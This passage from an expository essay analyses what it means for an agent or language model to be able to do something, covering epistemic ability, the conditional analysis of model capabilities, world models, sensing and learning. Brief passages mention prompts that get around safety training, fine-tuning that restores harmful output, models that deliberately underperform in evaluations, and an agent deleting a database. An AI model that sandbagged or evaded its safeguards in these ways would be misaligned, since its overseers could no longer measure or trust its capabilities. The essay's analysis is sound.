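The theories also treat mistakes differently. In Moore's, whatever an agent knows is true, because he thinks that believing in a plan is not enough to make an agent able to achieve the goal. He also rejects the principle that an agent always knows what it doesn't know, since a person with a false belief lacks knowledge but thinks he has it. Lespérance and colleagues differ on both points. Their agents always know whether they know something, but what they know can be false, because the conditions on K do not require the actual situation to be among the agent's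 alternatives. Suppose the treasure is behind door 1 and the agent is wrongly convinced that it is behind door 2. Its only alternative is s₂, where "take door 2" works, so Can is true even though door 2 actually leads to the monster. Epistemic ability requires knowledge, so defining it requires adding the condition that the actual situation is always among the alternatives.

Fervari and colleagues assume that knowledge is true and that agents recognise their own ignorance. In their logic, it follows that an agent that does not know how to reach a goal always knows that it does not. This property is convenient, but it rests on the model's assumptions, and whether language models come close to it has to be measured.

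All of these theories idealise by leaving out probability, so a remote possibility counts as much as a likely one. If a robot knows the combination but cannot rule out that the lock has jammed, then every strategy fails in the alternative where it has. By the definition of Can, the robot is therefore unable to open the safe, even if the chance of a jam is one in a million.

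## Reliable success without that knowledge

Suppose an engineer builds a machine that turns a dial to 34125 whenever someone presses its button, and an office fits it to a safe with that combination. The machine opens the safe every morning for ten years. Nothing in it represents a safe, a combination or a reason why those movements work, yet the office manager would say that it can open the safe. The definition of Can requires an agent to know that its strategy works, and this machine doesn't seem to know anything.

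Philosophers have often explained ability without mentioning knowledge. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, traces one influential account, the conditional analysis, to David Hume and G. E. Moore. In G. E. Moore's 1912 version, a person could have acted otherwise if he would have done so had he chosen to. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the idea to machine learning. Roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

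### The conditional analysis of a model's abilities

One premise of Harding and Sharadin's analysis is that an evaluator must first say what counts as doing φ, the task in question. For "adding two-digit numbers", the queries are pairs of numbers, and an answer succeeds if it is their sum.

The evaluator must also say what the model is. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its parameters and architecture, the function that scores each possible next token. They count everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the procedure that picks a token from the scores, any tools, and any filter on the output. This is narrower than the definition of an agent as model plus harness, but they regard the choice as largely a convention. In their view, any feature that stays fixed in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model.

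One correct answer is weak evidence that a model has an ability, so the model has to succeed reliably across a range of queries. But failure under one set of background conditions doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, because it often succeeds when given a different prompt. Harding and Sharadin therefore distinguish competence, which the model keeps across settings, from performance, which varies with the setting. Together, these premises support what they take to be the working assumption of most machine learning researchers: a model can do φ if it reliably does φ under at least one set of background conditions.

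They think this is still too generous, because a model may get the right answers by doing something else. Their example is Kevin, who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries and is always right. It turns out that he only separates the vases in good condition from the damaged ones, and in this collection the forgeries happen to be the damaged ones. To exclude such coincidences, they add the condition about trying:

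`Able(M, φ) ⇔ ∃B such that, reliably across queries for φ: Tries(M, φ) → Succeeds(M, φ)`

B is a set of background conditions. Tries(M, φ) means that "this output is directed at φ" explains the output better than any rival hypothesis does, not that the model has intentions. A good explanation predicts what the model would have produced if the input had been different.

Harding and Sharadin turn this into a behavioural test with two parts. The output must change when the evaluator changes something that matters to φ, and stay the same when he changes something that doesn't. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer will change when 23 becomes 24 but not when the question asks for "the sum of" the numbers instead. If the prompt began with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would still be correct, but it would stay at 57 when 23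 became 24. If the prompt asked for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happened to output 57, the answer would probably change when the wording did.

A model can also try and fail. If it answers 56 to 23 + 34 and 57 to 24 + 34 regardless of how the evaluator words the questions, both answers are wrong, but they follow the numbers closely enough to count as an attempt at addition.

The evaluator runs many queries under several sets of background conditions and uses a test he fixed in advance to decide whether the model tried on each one. He discards the outputs on which it did not try and measures how often the rest succeed. If the model reliably succeeds under any one set of conditions, it has the ability. The evaluator may also use non-behavioural evidence, by intervening on the model's internal representations to find out what it is computing.

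A high benchmark score is therefore not enough. Harding and Sharadin cite McCoy and colleagues, who found in 2019 that much of the language model BERT's score on a test of logical inference came from crude rules. For example, it tended to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples built to make those rules fail. In another case, researchers testing GPT-4 on cause and effect found that it had memorised most of the dataset.

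The condition about trying also answers an objection to letting the evaluator choose the background conditions, which is that he could make the model "reliably succeed" at anything by putting the answers into the prompt. Those runs don't count, because the best explanation of the model's output would be that it repeats what is in the prompt. For the same reason, giving each of two models the prompt that suits it best doesn't make the comparison unfair.

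### Lookup tables, luck, filters and refusals

Suppose a program stores the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and finds the right entry however the user phrases the question. It passes both parts of the behavioural test and never makes a mistake, so on this analysis it can add two-digit numbers. Many people will object that it isn't adding. Harding and Sharadin accept a similar verdict about Kevin: if he had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say that he can detect forgeries. They also concede that no behavioural test can distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. Someone who cares how the program gets its sums can include the method in the success condition and look inside the program.

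An incomplete table causes more trouble. Suppose the program stores half of the sums and answers "I don't know" to the rest. For a stored pair, the answer changes with the numbers but not with the wording, so the evaluator counts it as an attempt. For a missing pair, the answer stays the same when one number is changed to give another missing pair, so the evaluator discards it. The evaluator therefore keeps only correct answers, even though the program fails on half of all pairs.

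Harding and Sharadin guard against this in general terms by warning against ascribing an ability to a model that tries on only a narrow range of queries. Their definition also gives a better result than their test, because "it looks up stored answers", unlike "it adds", predicts the "I don't know" on missing pairs. The weakness is in the test, which requires the output to change but not to become correct.

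Lucky successes are easier to exclude. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model, UNIFORM, that picks every token at random whatever the input. It will occasionally answer 57 to 23 + 34, and in the objective sense it can produce any text, just as a person who guesses 34125 can open the safe. But its answers change when only the wording of the question does, so it never tries to add, and the evaluator has no attempts to judge. On the simplest logical reading, "if it tries, it succeeds" is true of any model that never tries, so UNIFORM would have every ability. The analysis therefore has to require that the model try often enough for its successes to be meaningful.

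Sometimes an obstacle blocks an ability that the agent has. Suppose a content filter stops every harmful text a model writes before a user sees it. Harding and Sharadin hold that the model keeps its general ability to write such texts but lacks the specific ability to do so when deployed with the filter. A specific ability is tied to an occasion, as in "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch", while a general ability is not, as in "Jian can hit a home run". Philosophers say that the filter *masks* the general ability, as bubble wrap around a vase masks a person's ability to break it. Which ability matters depends on the evaluator's purpose. A chatbot's users have access only to the filtered system, but somebody who steals the model's parameters can run it without the filter.

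An agent can also have a specific ability without the general one. If Kevin has memorised a few hundred vases and works for an auctioneer who sells no others, he can detect forgeries in that job, though not in general. Similarly, the machine in the office can open that safe but few others.

The hardest case is a system that is never disposed to try. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on human judgements of their outputs. Harding and Sharadin argue that this usually leaves a model's capacity for hate speech intact and only reduces how often it tries to produce it. Their evidence is that the training changes the model relatively little, some prompts get around it, and a little further training undoes it.

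Suppose the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt led the model to try to produce hate speech. Most of us would say that it can no longer do so. But it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried, in which case the analysis implies that it has the ability. Harding and Sharadin admit that this is a problem, although they doubt that the conditional is clearly true or false in such a case. Conditional analyses of human ability have long faced this difficulty. For example, a nervous dancer may dance well as long as she isn't trying to.

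Harding and Sharadin offer an amendment that Mandelkern and colleagues devised for people in 2017. Under it, an agent can do φ if some action ψ is practically available to it and trying to do ψ would normally lead it to do φ. The dancer may be able to dance by trying to follow the music. Harding and Sharadin measure how available an action is to a language model by the probability that the model produces text that carries it out. If no prompt makes any such text appreciably likely, the perfectly trained model lacks the ability.

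This amendment gives the verdict most people want, but it relies on the probability of producing a text, which depends on how readily the model tries. The original analysis set that aside as a matter of performance. The amendment also conflicts with another of the original claims, that when a little extra training brings out a behaviour, this is indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. An hour of extra training might restore hate speech to the perfectly trained model. The amendment would then imply that the model had lacked the ability, while the evidence from training would suggest that it had it all along.

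An evaluator can avoid choosing between these verdicts by reporting both how often the model tries and how often it succeeds when it tries. Where people care about what the model will actually do, Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting its propensity to try. Both rates are hard to measure in a model that deliberately underperforms.

### Ability as success across possible situations

Jaster rejects the simple conditional analysis of ability and its main rival, which she calls possibilism. Possibilism equates having an ability with a suitably restricted possibility that the agent performs the act. She proposes instead that having an ability means succeeding in a sufficient proportion of possible situations.

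This "success view" makes ability a matter of degree. A robot that knows the combination can therefore open the safe despite a one-in-a-million chance of a jam, even though that chance was enough to make Can false. The view also suggests a way to understand general and specific abilities. To find out whether the office machine can open its own safe, we consider situations in which the combination is 34125. To find out whether it can open safes in general, we let the combination vary over all 100,000 five-digit numbers, and the machine succeeds in one case in 100,000.

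Counting possible situations also excludes some of the successes that Harding and Sharadin exclude by requiring trying. Kevin is always right about the vases in front of him, but he would fail with many other possible collections, where some genuine Ming vases are chipped and some forgeries are spotless. Counting those collections lowers his proportion of successes. Jaster's account also covers behaviour that is not action, such as digesting or reading a street sign without meaning to. An evaluator who finds it odd to speak of a model as trying may prefer an account that doesn't always require it.

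Any such account requires someone to decide which situations count, and with what weight, because there are infinitely many of them. Someone must also decide in what proportion of them the agent has to succeed, which depends on the stakes. A chess program that wins nine games in ten can play chess, but few patients would accept a surgical robot with the same record. The threshold may be far lower for harmful capabilities. Harding and Sharadin note that a single situation in which a model produces hate speech may be enough to cause concern. Once someone has made these decisions, the proportion corresponds closely to reliability, which an evaluator can estimate from repeated runs.

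### Whether broad competence requires a model of the world

The machine in the office reaches one goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is competent at a great many goals in the same environment, its choices determine an approximately correct model of how that environment responds to its actions.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The probability that action a leads from state s to state s′ is P_ss′(a). These probabilities never change, every state can eventually lead to every other, and the agent always sees the complete current state. Its policy takes a goal and the history so far, and returns an action without any randomness.

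The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals chain several of these in order or offer alternatives. A maintenance robot, for instance, may have to either complete a sequence of repair steps or find an engineer and alert him. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest chain. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to depth n the agent satisfies

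`P(success of the agent) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent)`

With δ = 0.1, the agent does at least 90% as well as any agent could. If the best possible agent would reach a goal half the time, this one must reach it at least 45% of the time. The assumption concerns only the agent's performance, so the theorem holds whatever the agent's design or training.

An observer can recover the probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes, and the observer doesn't know this figure. The observer gives the robot a goal involving ten pushes, which it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. One requires the door to open at most r times, and the other requires it to open more than r times. The robot's choice of action shows which one it is pursuing. The observer then repeats the test with different values of r.

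With r = 2, "more than twice" has a probability of 62%, so it is the best bet. With r = 3, "at most three times" has a probability of 65%, so the best bet switches. From the switch between 2 and 3, the observer can infer that the door opens on somewhere between 26% and 36% of pushes. More pushes would narrow the range. The observer can do this without touching the door, by checking what the policy would choose. An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate rougher.

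Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

`|P̂_ss′(a) − P_ss′(a)| ≤ √( 2 P_ss′(a) (1 − P_ss′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )`

These are some of the values that the formula gives:

| True probability | Goal depth n | δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.098 |
| 0.3 | 500 | 0.1 | 0.031 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 5,000 | 0.9 | 0.029 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.0067 |

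The error shrinks as the goals get longer, even for an agent that is only a tenth as successful as the best possible one. Rare events are an exception. In the last row, the error may be almost seven times the true probability, so an agent could meet the standard of competence and still be badly wrong about something that happens once in a thousand attempts.

When n = 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no method can recover any information about the transition probabilities from the policy of an optimal myopic agent, which pursues only goals that it must reach immediately after its first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work, so the same policy may be optimal whatever those probabilities are.

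The assumption of competence at every goal is very strong, although the proof needs only n suitably chosen goals. Richens and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails by training agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the recovery procedure still produced a model with a low average error. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals, so competence on average seems to be enough, at least in an environment this small.

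The theorem does not cover agents that see only part of their environment, so it excludes most practical tasks, including opening a safe whose hidden combination may vary. It also does not show that the agent uses the model to choose its actions. The theorem applies as much to an enormous table listing the right action for every history and every goal as it does to a robot that plans ahead. An observer could extract the probabilities from the table, but the table never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues accordingly make no claim about what the agent knows. They have shown that broad competence over several steps requires *information* about the environment, but epistemic ability requires more than information.

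### Knowledge that a designer ascribes

Computer scientists have a notion of knowledge that requires only information. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) describes a system with an environment and several components, each with a local state. A global state combines the state of the environment with all the local states. A component knows a fact in a given global state if the fact is true in every global state of the system in which that component has the same local state.

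Suppose a robot's arm contains a switch that closes only when the door of a safe opens. The switch is part of the robot's local state, and the safe is open in every possible global state in which the switch is closed. When the switch is closed, the robot therefore knows that the safe is open, even if its program never reads the switch. Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge external. Designers use it to reason about a system, but the machine cannot answer questions based on it. They contrast it with the older approach in AI, under which a machine knows the facts stored in its data structures.

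What a machine knows in this sense depends on which global states the designer considers possible. If the designer learns that the switch sometimes sticks, the robot no longer knows that the safe is open, although the robot has not changed. Fagin and colleagues show that the logical laws of such knowledge also vary with assumptions about the system, such as whether its components ever forget.

Designers can use such a notion to match machines to jobs. In *Knowledge Considerations in Robotics and Distribution of Robotic Tasks*, Brafman and Shoham (1995) define the knowledge complexity of a task and the knowledge capability of a robot, and apply their formalism to distributing tasks among robots automatically. They returned to the subject with Joseph Halpern in *On the Knowledge Requirements of Tasks* (1998).

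Under the external notion of knowledge, the machine in the office surprisingly has epistemic ability. Suppose the designer considers only situations in which the combination is 34125. The machine's movements open the safe in all of them, so in this sense it knows that they will. It also knows which movement comes next, because its local state determines the movement. These are the two conditions for epistemic ability, and any deterministic machine meets them if its program succeeds in every situation the designer allows for. If knowledge meant only this, epistemic ability would require nothing more than success in all of those situations.

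The distinction is useful only if the agent itself can access the knowledge and combine it with new information, apply it to another goal, or report it. Suppose someone raises the last digit of the combination by one and tells both the machine and a human clerk. The clerk, who knew the old number, dials 34126, but the machine cannot take in the message, so it dials 34125 and fails for the first time in ten years.

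An agent can also use knowledge that it cannot report. If the robot's program stops the dial as soon as the switch closes, the robot uses the information that the safe is open, but it may have no way to tell anyone. An evaluator who relied on its answers would underestimate what it knows, and would learn more by giving it a different task that depends on the same fact, such as fetching a document once the safe is open.

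## How sensing extends what an agent can achieve

The agent in front of the two doors could reach the treasure once one door had a window. Looking through the window does not move anything, and a strategy that leads to the treasure already existed, but the agent could follow it only after looking.

Lespérance and colleagues describe this effect with a rule for updating the agent's alternatives. After any action, the agent takes each situation it considered possible and works out what the action would have led to there. After a sensing action, it also discards the situations in which it would have observed something else. For an agent that checks whether a tree is down, the rule is:

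`K(s*, do(senseDown, s)) ≡ ∃s′ [K(s′, s) ∧ s* = do(senseDown, s′) ∧ (Down(s′) ≡ Down(s))]`

Here s is the actual situation and s′ is one of the agent's alternatives. The last condition keeps s′ only if the tree is down in both s and s′ or in neither, so after the check the agent knows whether the tree is down. A similar rule covers a robot that reads a safe's combination from a piece of paper. Before reading, the robot has alternatives for all 100,000 possible combinations, and afterwards it has only those with the actual combination.

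An agent's sensing only has to distinguish situations that require different actions. In *Representing the Knowledge of a Robot*, Thielscher describes a robot that knows at least one of two doors is open, but not which. To find an open door, it needs to look at only one of them. If door 1 is open, the state of door 2 doesn't matter, and if door 1 is closed, the robot can infer that door 2 is open.

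### Plans that work without observation

Some tasks require no sensing. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) uses a standard example called the lava problem, in which a robot moves left or right along a row of five squares. Square 3 is the goal and square 5 is lava. If the robot tries to move left from square 1, it stays there. The robot starts on one of the first four squares and doesn't know which.

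The sequence "left, right, right" takes the robot to the goal from every start. From square 1 or 2, the robot is in square 1 after the first move, and the next two moves take it to square 3. From square 4, it reaches the goal on its first move and stays there whatever it does next. Engineers call such a fixed sequence an open-loop plan. A robot that knows the layout has epistemic ability without a sensor, because one sequence works in all its alternatives.

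This changes if the robot must reach the goal within two moves. From square 1 it has to go right twice, but from square 4 moving right first lands it in the lava, so no fixed sequence works from both. A robot that can see which square it is on can meet the deadline from every start, using a plan that branches on what it sees.

### The tree that needs an unknown number of chops

Lespérance and colleagues test their definition of Can with an example in which an agent wants to cut down a tree. Each chop reduces the number of remaining chops by one, and the tree is down when that number reaches zero. The agent knows that the number is finite but cannot rule out any particular number, however large. It can check at any time whether the tree is down.

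A suitable strategy alternates checking and chopping. The agent starts with a check, chops if the tree is still up, and then checks again. It always knows what to do next, because that depends only on its last action and what it saw. The strategy also works in every alternative. If the tree needs n chops, the agent finishes after n chops and n + 1 checks, and it knows from the last check that the tree is down. Both conditions hold, so Can is true.

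Suppose the tree actually needs seven chops. The agent will then take 15 actions, but it cannot know this when it starts. Its knowledge of the number is only *de dicto*:

`Know(∃k: k chops fell the tree)` is true, but `∃k Know(k chops fell the tree)` is false.

The agent knows that some number is enough, but doesn't know of any specific number that would be. It can still have the ability because the strategy doesn't specify a number. Ability requires only *de re* knowledge of the strategy, which the agent has.

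If an onlooker knows that seven chops are enough and tells the agent, it can chop seven times without checking and save eight actions. With a limit of ten actions, the agent has the epistemic ability to fell the tree in time only if it is told. Without that information, the tree might need eleven chops for all the agent knows. The agent has the objective ability either way, because the onlooker can prove that a short enough sequence exists.

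Without the check, the agent learns from each chop only that it has chopped. After seven chops the tree is down, but the agent still considers it possible that the tree needs eight, or a thousand. However often it chops, some larger number remains possible, so it never reaches a situation in which it knows that the tree is down. Can is therefore false, even though the tree is no harder to fell than before. The agent needs the check because it knows no upper limit on the number of chops. If it knew that no tree needs more than twenty, and extra chops did no harm, it could chop twenty times without checking.

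The agent also relies on knowing that every chop makes progress. A coding agent that edits a program and reruns the tests until they pass can similarly tell from the tests when to stop, but usually nothing guarantees that each edit brings the program closer to passing. It might go on editing forever, so it does not know in advance that this loop will reach the goal.

### Counting steps back from the goal

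It would be natural to define ability by counting steps back from the goal. An agent can achieve φ in zero steps if it already knows that φ holds. It can achieve φ in at most k steps if it can do so in at most k − 1, or if there is an action after which it knows that k − 1 steps will be enough:

`Can⁰(φ, s) := Know(φ, s)`

`Canᵏ(φ, s) := Canᵏ⁻¹(φ, s) ∨ ∃a Know(Canᵏ⁻¹(φ, do(a, now)), s)`

With a window, the agent at the doors can reach the treasure in two steps, by looking and then walking through the right door. For the tree, there is no k for which the agent knows that k steps will be enough, because it always considers it possible that the tree needs more than k chops.

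Lespérance and colleagues also considered a definition without step numbers, but it fails too. It uses the smallest set that contains every situation in which the agent knows that the goal holds, and every situation in which the agent knows of an action that will lead into the set. In the tree example, the set starts with the situations in which the agent knows that the tree is down. No single action is sure to lead into it from outside, because the agent learns nothing from a chop and a check may show that the tree is still standing. The set therefore never grows, and the agent's starting situation remains outside it.

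This definition's failure on the tree led them to Can, which applies to a whole strategy at once. The strategy must end in each alternative, but the number of steps may differ between them. The step-by-step definitions in effect require a single number of steps that is large enough for every tree.

### Why a common way of looking ahead fails

Planning programs often make the same mistake. Sardiña, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *On Ability to Autonomously Execute Agent Programs with Sensing*, examine a common method in which the planner searches through possible states of the agent's knowledge. At each sensing step, the planner works out which results are consistent with what the agent would know by then. It accepts a plan only if the agent can succeed after each of these results.

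This seems sensible, but the method rejects the obvious program for the tree:

`while ¬Down do chop; look`

After the first chop, the result "still up" is consistent with the agent's knowledge, because the tree may need two chops. After the second, it is still consistent, because the tree may need three. The planner can follow this branch forever without reaching a point where the tree falls. But every tree falls after a finite number of chops, so the endless run is impossible even though every finite part of it is possible.

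Sardiña and colleagues repair the method by first choosing one possible environment and then taking all the sensing results from it. An agent knows how to execute a program that leaves no choices open if, in every environment compatible with its initial information, the program ends and the agent always knows the next step. If a tree needs seven chops, the agent sees "still up" six times and "down" once, then stops. The program also ends for every other tree, so the agent counts as able to fell the tree.

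If the planner could then choose the agent's actions to suit that environment, the agent at the doors would count as able even without a window. So when a program leaves choices open, Sardiña and colleagues require a single program without open choices that works in all the environments.

Sardiña and colleagues also prove that whenever the common method accepts a program, a plan without loops can do the same job. Such a plan has a maximum number of steps that can be calculated in advance, so the method can only recognise an ability to reach a goal within a known number of steps. They consider the method acceptable for building planners, but wrong as a definition of what an agent can do. If such a planner finds no plan, the agent may still be able to reach the goal.

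### How simple the agent's program can be

The program for the tree is easy to execute because it tests only the result of the agent's latest look. Levesque's simple plan language allows only tests of this kind. In *What robots can do*, Lin and Levesque (1998) prove that this language is enough for every goal that a robot can effectively achieve. They start from a description of the initial state and of the robot's basic actions, some of which return a yes-or-no observation. "Effectively" is a term from the theory of computation for what a mechanical procedure can do. They compare their theorem to the classic result that Turing machines, which are very simple abstract computers, can compute exactly the recursive functions.

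According to Lespérance and colleagues, a robot that runs programs in this language doesn't have to remember earlier sensor readings or reason about the state of the world. So if a goal is effectively achievable, a robot this simple can reach it, given the right program. Someone still has to find that program, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot could. Levesque's 1996 paper *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?* counts a program as a plan only if the robot knows at the outset that it will lead to the goal. A robot that merely receives a program from an engineer may reach the goal without knowing beforehand that it will.

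### Sensors that make mistakes

All these results assume that the agent's observations are correct. Suppose instead that the treasure is equally likely to be behind either door, and that a look through the window gives the right answer 90% of the time. An agent that guesses succeeds 50% of the time, and one that follows a single look succeeds 90% of the time. If it takes three independent looks and follows the majority, it succeeds when all three are right or exactly two are:

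`0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972`

| Independent looks | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% |

A second look alone doesn't help, because the two looks disagree 18% of the time and the agent then has to guess. A third look helps only in those cases, so an agent that stops as soon as two looks agree still succeeds 97.2% of the time but takes only 2.18 looks on average.

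These figures hold only if the errors in the three looks are independent. If dirt on the glass causes the mistakes, all three looks may be wrong together, and the probability of success may stay at 90%.

Can is false here, as it is for the lock that may have jammed, no matter how many times the agent looks, because most of its looks could be wrong. With noisy sensors, stating the required reliability is more useful. For example, if the agent has to succeed 95% of the time, one look is too few and three are enough.

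The value of a look also depends on how well the agent would do without it. Suppose the treasure is behind door 1 with a probability of 95%. An agent that always takes door 1 succeeds 95% of the time, while one that follows a single look succeeds only 90% of the time. A single look cannot improve the agent's choice, because even if it points to door 2, the treasure is still more likely to be behind door 1. With three looks, an agent that takes door 2 only when all three point to it succeeds 98.55% of the time.

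### The best that any agent could do with a sensor

Majumdar and colleagues study how well any agent could do with a given sensor, however it chooses its actions and however much computing power it has. They mention the dispute over which sensors self-driving cars need, in which Tesla favours cameras alone and Waymo a wider range. If cameras provide too little information for some level of safety, better software cannot achieve that level.

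For a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, their upper bound depends on two quantities. R⊥ is the highest expected reward that an agent can get without observing anything. I(o; s) is the information that the observation o provides about the state s. The highest expected reward with the sensor, R*, must satisfy

`D(R* ‖ R⊥) ≤ I(o; s)`

`where D(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))`

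D is zero when p equals q and grows as p rises above q. The more an agent needs to improve on the success rate it could achieve without sensing, the more information it needs.

With two equally likely doors, R⊥ is 0.5. One look with 90% accuracy provides 0.53 bits of information, and the upper bound on the probability of success is exactly 90%, which the agent reaches by choosing the door that the look indicates. Three looks provide 0.86 bits and raise the bound to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.2% that the agent can achieve. The bound can also be much too high. If the treasure is behind door 1 with a probability of 95%, the bound for one look is 100%, although no agent can do better than 95%. Majumdar and colleagues allow other measures of information in the formula, and one of these, total variation, lowers the bound to 99%.

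For tasks with several decisions, the bound is calculated backwards from the last step. In the lava problem, the robot gets a reward at each of five time steps: 1 at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere. If its sensor reports a random square, the upper bound is 3.5, and "left, right, right" gets 3.425 on average. A robot that always saw its square correctly would get 4.1.

Majumdar and colleagues also use the bounds to compare sensors. In one task, a robot uses a noisy depth sensor, either dense or sparse, to avoid obstacles. If a robot with the dense sensor achieves a higher expected reward than the upper bound for the sparse one, the dense sensor is better for this task, however well the robot with the sparse sensor is programmed. When they estimate a bound from random samples, it holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

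These conclusions depend on how accurately the evaluator models the task and the sensor. If the evaluator underestimates how much the sensor reveals, an agent may exceed the supposed limit. Software agents can also have limited sensors, such as a harness that shows an AI model only the first 1,000 characters of an error log. If the cause of the error appears later in the log, a stronger model cannot read it either, although it may guess better from its knowledge of similar programs.

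### Seeing the difference and knowing what to do

When no single course of action works in all the situations an agent may be in, the agent has to tell some of those situations apart to achieve its goal. This may not be enough, because the agent may still not know what to do. For example, a chess player can see every piece on the board without knowing the winning move, and looking again won't help him find it.

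Thielscher separates the two requirements with two robots, Blindie and Dumbie. Each robot's goal is to enter a room, but it must know that the door is open before going in. A button next to the door opens it if closed and closes it if open.

Blindie knows what the button does but cannot sense the door. If the door is open, Blindie could enter at once, but it doesn't know that. Pressing the button doesn't help, because it closes the door if it was open and opens it if it was closed. Thielscher proves that Blindie remains uncertain after any number of presses. A robot that can also see the door can look first and press the button only if the door is closed.

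The robot Dumbie knows that the door is closed, but not what the button does. The update rule of Lespérance and colleagues cannot describe Dumbie, because it assumes that an agent knows the effects of its actions. Thielscher therefore specifies an action's effects separately from what the robot knows about them. After pressing the button, Dumbie considers it possible either that the door has opened or that nothing has changed.

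Thielscher proves that Dumbie can never know that the door is open, but the only action available in this proof is pressing the button. If Dumbie could look again after pressing, it would see the open door and could go in, although it could not have known beforehand that pressing would work.

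## How learning extends what an agent can achieve

The robot Dumbie learns something about how its environment works when it presses its button and looks at the door, whereas a robot that only looks at the door learns which state the environment is in.

In his 1977 lecture *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy describes an experienced air traveller who has to change planes. The traveller rarely asks beforehand how to get from one flight to the next, because he is confident that he will find information he can understand when he needs it. He may have epistemic ability even though he doesn't know the route. For that, he only has to know that following the airport's directions will get him to the gate, and that he will know at each junction which way they point. But his confidence comes from other airports, so he is wrong about what he can do if this one has no signs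 in a language he reads.

The traveller must also be able to use what he finds. McCarthy distinguishes information that a program can plug in, such as a telephone number to dial, from information that it has to combine with other facts, such as the answer to "How can I get in touch with Mike?" A gate number is easy to plug in, but a notice that the train between terminals has stopped running is harder to use, because the traveller has to work out another route and whether he still has time for it.

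### Now, during the attempt, or after further training

A developer who says that an agent can book flights on a particular airline's website may be making any of three claims, each of which requires a different test: that the agent already knows how to use the site, that it can work out how to use the site while making the booking, or that it could make the booking after further training, which changes the model's parameters.

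| Claim | What may change before the agent succeeds | What the evaluator holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| It can do it now | Its view of the current state | Parameters, harness, stored memory, earlier contact with the task |
| It can learn to do it during the attempt | Its memory and context as well | Parameters, harness, earlier contact with the task, type of feedback, number of actions, chances to start again, what memory survives between steps |
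| It could do it after further training | Its parameters as well | Training data, method and computing budget, then the harness and tasks for the final test |

The last claim is almost uninformative without a limit on the training, since engineers with enough data and computing power could overwrite a model's parameters with those of a better one. Somebody could test a claim that limits the training to 1,000 worked examples and one day on one processor. The trained system may also count as a new agent. It is a new model on Harding and Sharadin's definition, because its parameters have changed. But if the agent has the tools to start a training run itself within the time limit, the training is one of its actions and part of the attempt.

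Some systems fall between these claims. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported results on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. One entry, which scores 63.1% on the public games, carries learned parameters from one game to the next. Another, which scores 20.5%, leaves its model unchanged but rewrites its own instructions, memory and skills as it plays. For agents like these, the evaluator also has to fix the order of the games, because an agent has more experience when it starts the twentieth game than when it starts the first.

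### The safe as a search problem

Suppose a robot doesn't know a safe's five-digit combination, and the lock shows only whether the whole number is right. The robot can dial 00000, 00001 and so on, and will open the safe after at most 100,000 tries. If the combination is 34125, it succeeds on try 34,126. If the robot knows that it may keep trying and that it will notice when the door opens, it has epistemic ability from the start, because it knows that this one strategy works for every combination.

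Better feedback makes the search much shorter. Suppose the lock is worn and clicks when the robot gets a digit right. The robot can then find one digit at a time, with at most ten tries for each, or 50 in all. It finds 34125 in 20 tries.

| What the robot learns from each try | Most tries it can need |
|---|---|
| Whether the whole number is right | 100,000 |
| Whether the digit it is working on is right | 50 |
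| Whether the number is too high or too low | 17 |
| Which of the five digits are right | 10 |

If the robot learns whether its number is too high or too low, it can halve the range each time. If it learns which digits are right, it can dial 00000, 11111 and so on up to 88888. Any digit that it hasn't found by then must be a 9, so the tenth try opens the safe.

The difference lies in how much information each reply provides. A random five-digit combination contains 16.6 bits. On the first try, a reply about the whole number provides 0.00018 bits on average, because the robot is already nearly certain its guess is wrong. A reply about a single digit provides 0.47 bits.

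Now suppose the safe locks permanently after three errors. The robot can test only three numbers, so its chance of success is 3 in 100,000, or 0.003%. The clicks raise that chance only to 0.021% if every wrong digit counts as an error, because the robot can reach just 21 of the 100,000 combinations with two errors or fewer. It still has the objective ability to open the safe, since dialing 34125 would work, but it can no longer rely on trial and error to find that number. Similarly, a coding agent that deletes the only copy of a customer database may learn exactly what it did wrong, but it can't try again because the data is gone.

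Errors that the robot can recover from still take time. At ten seconds a try, the full search takes less than twelve days. If the lock shuts for an hour after every three errors, the search takes nearly four years. Whether the robot can open the safe by searching therefore depends on the deadline in the success condition.

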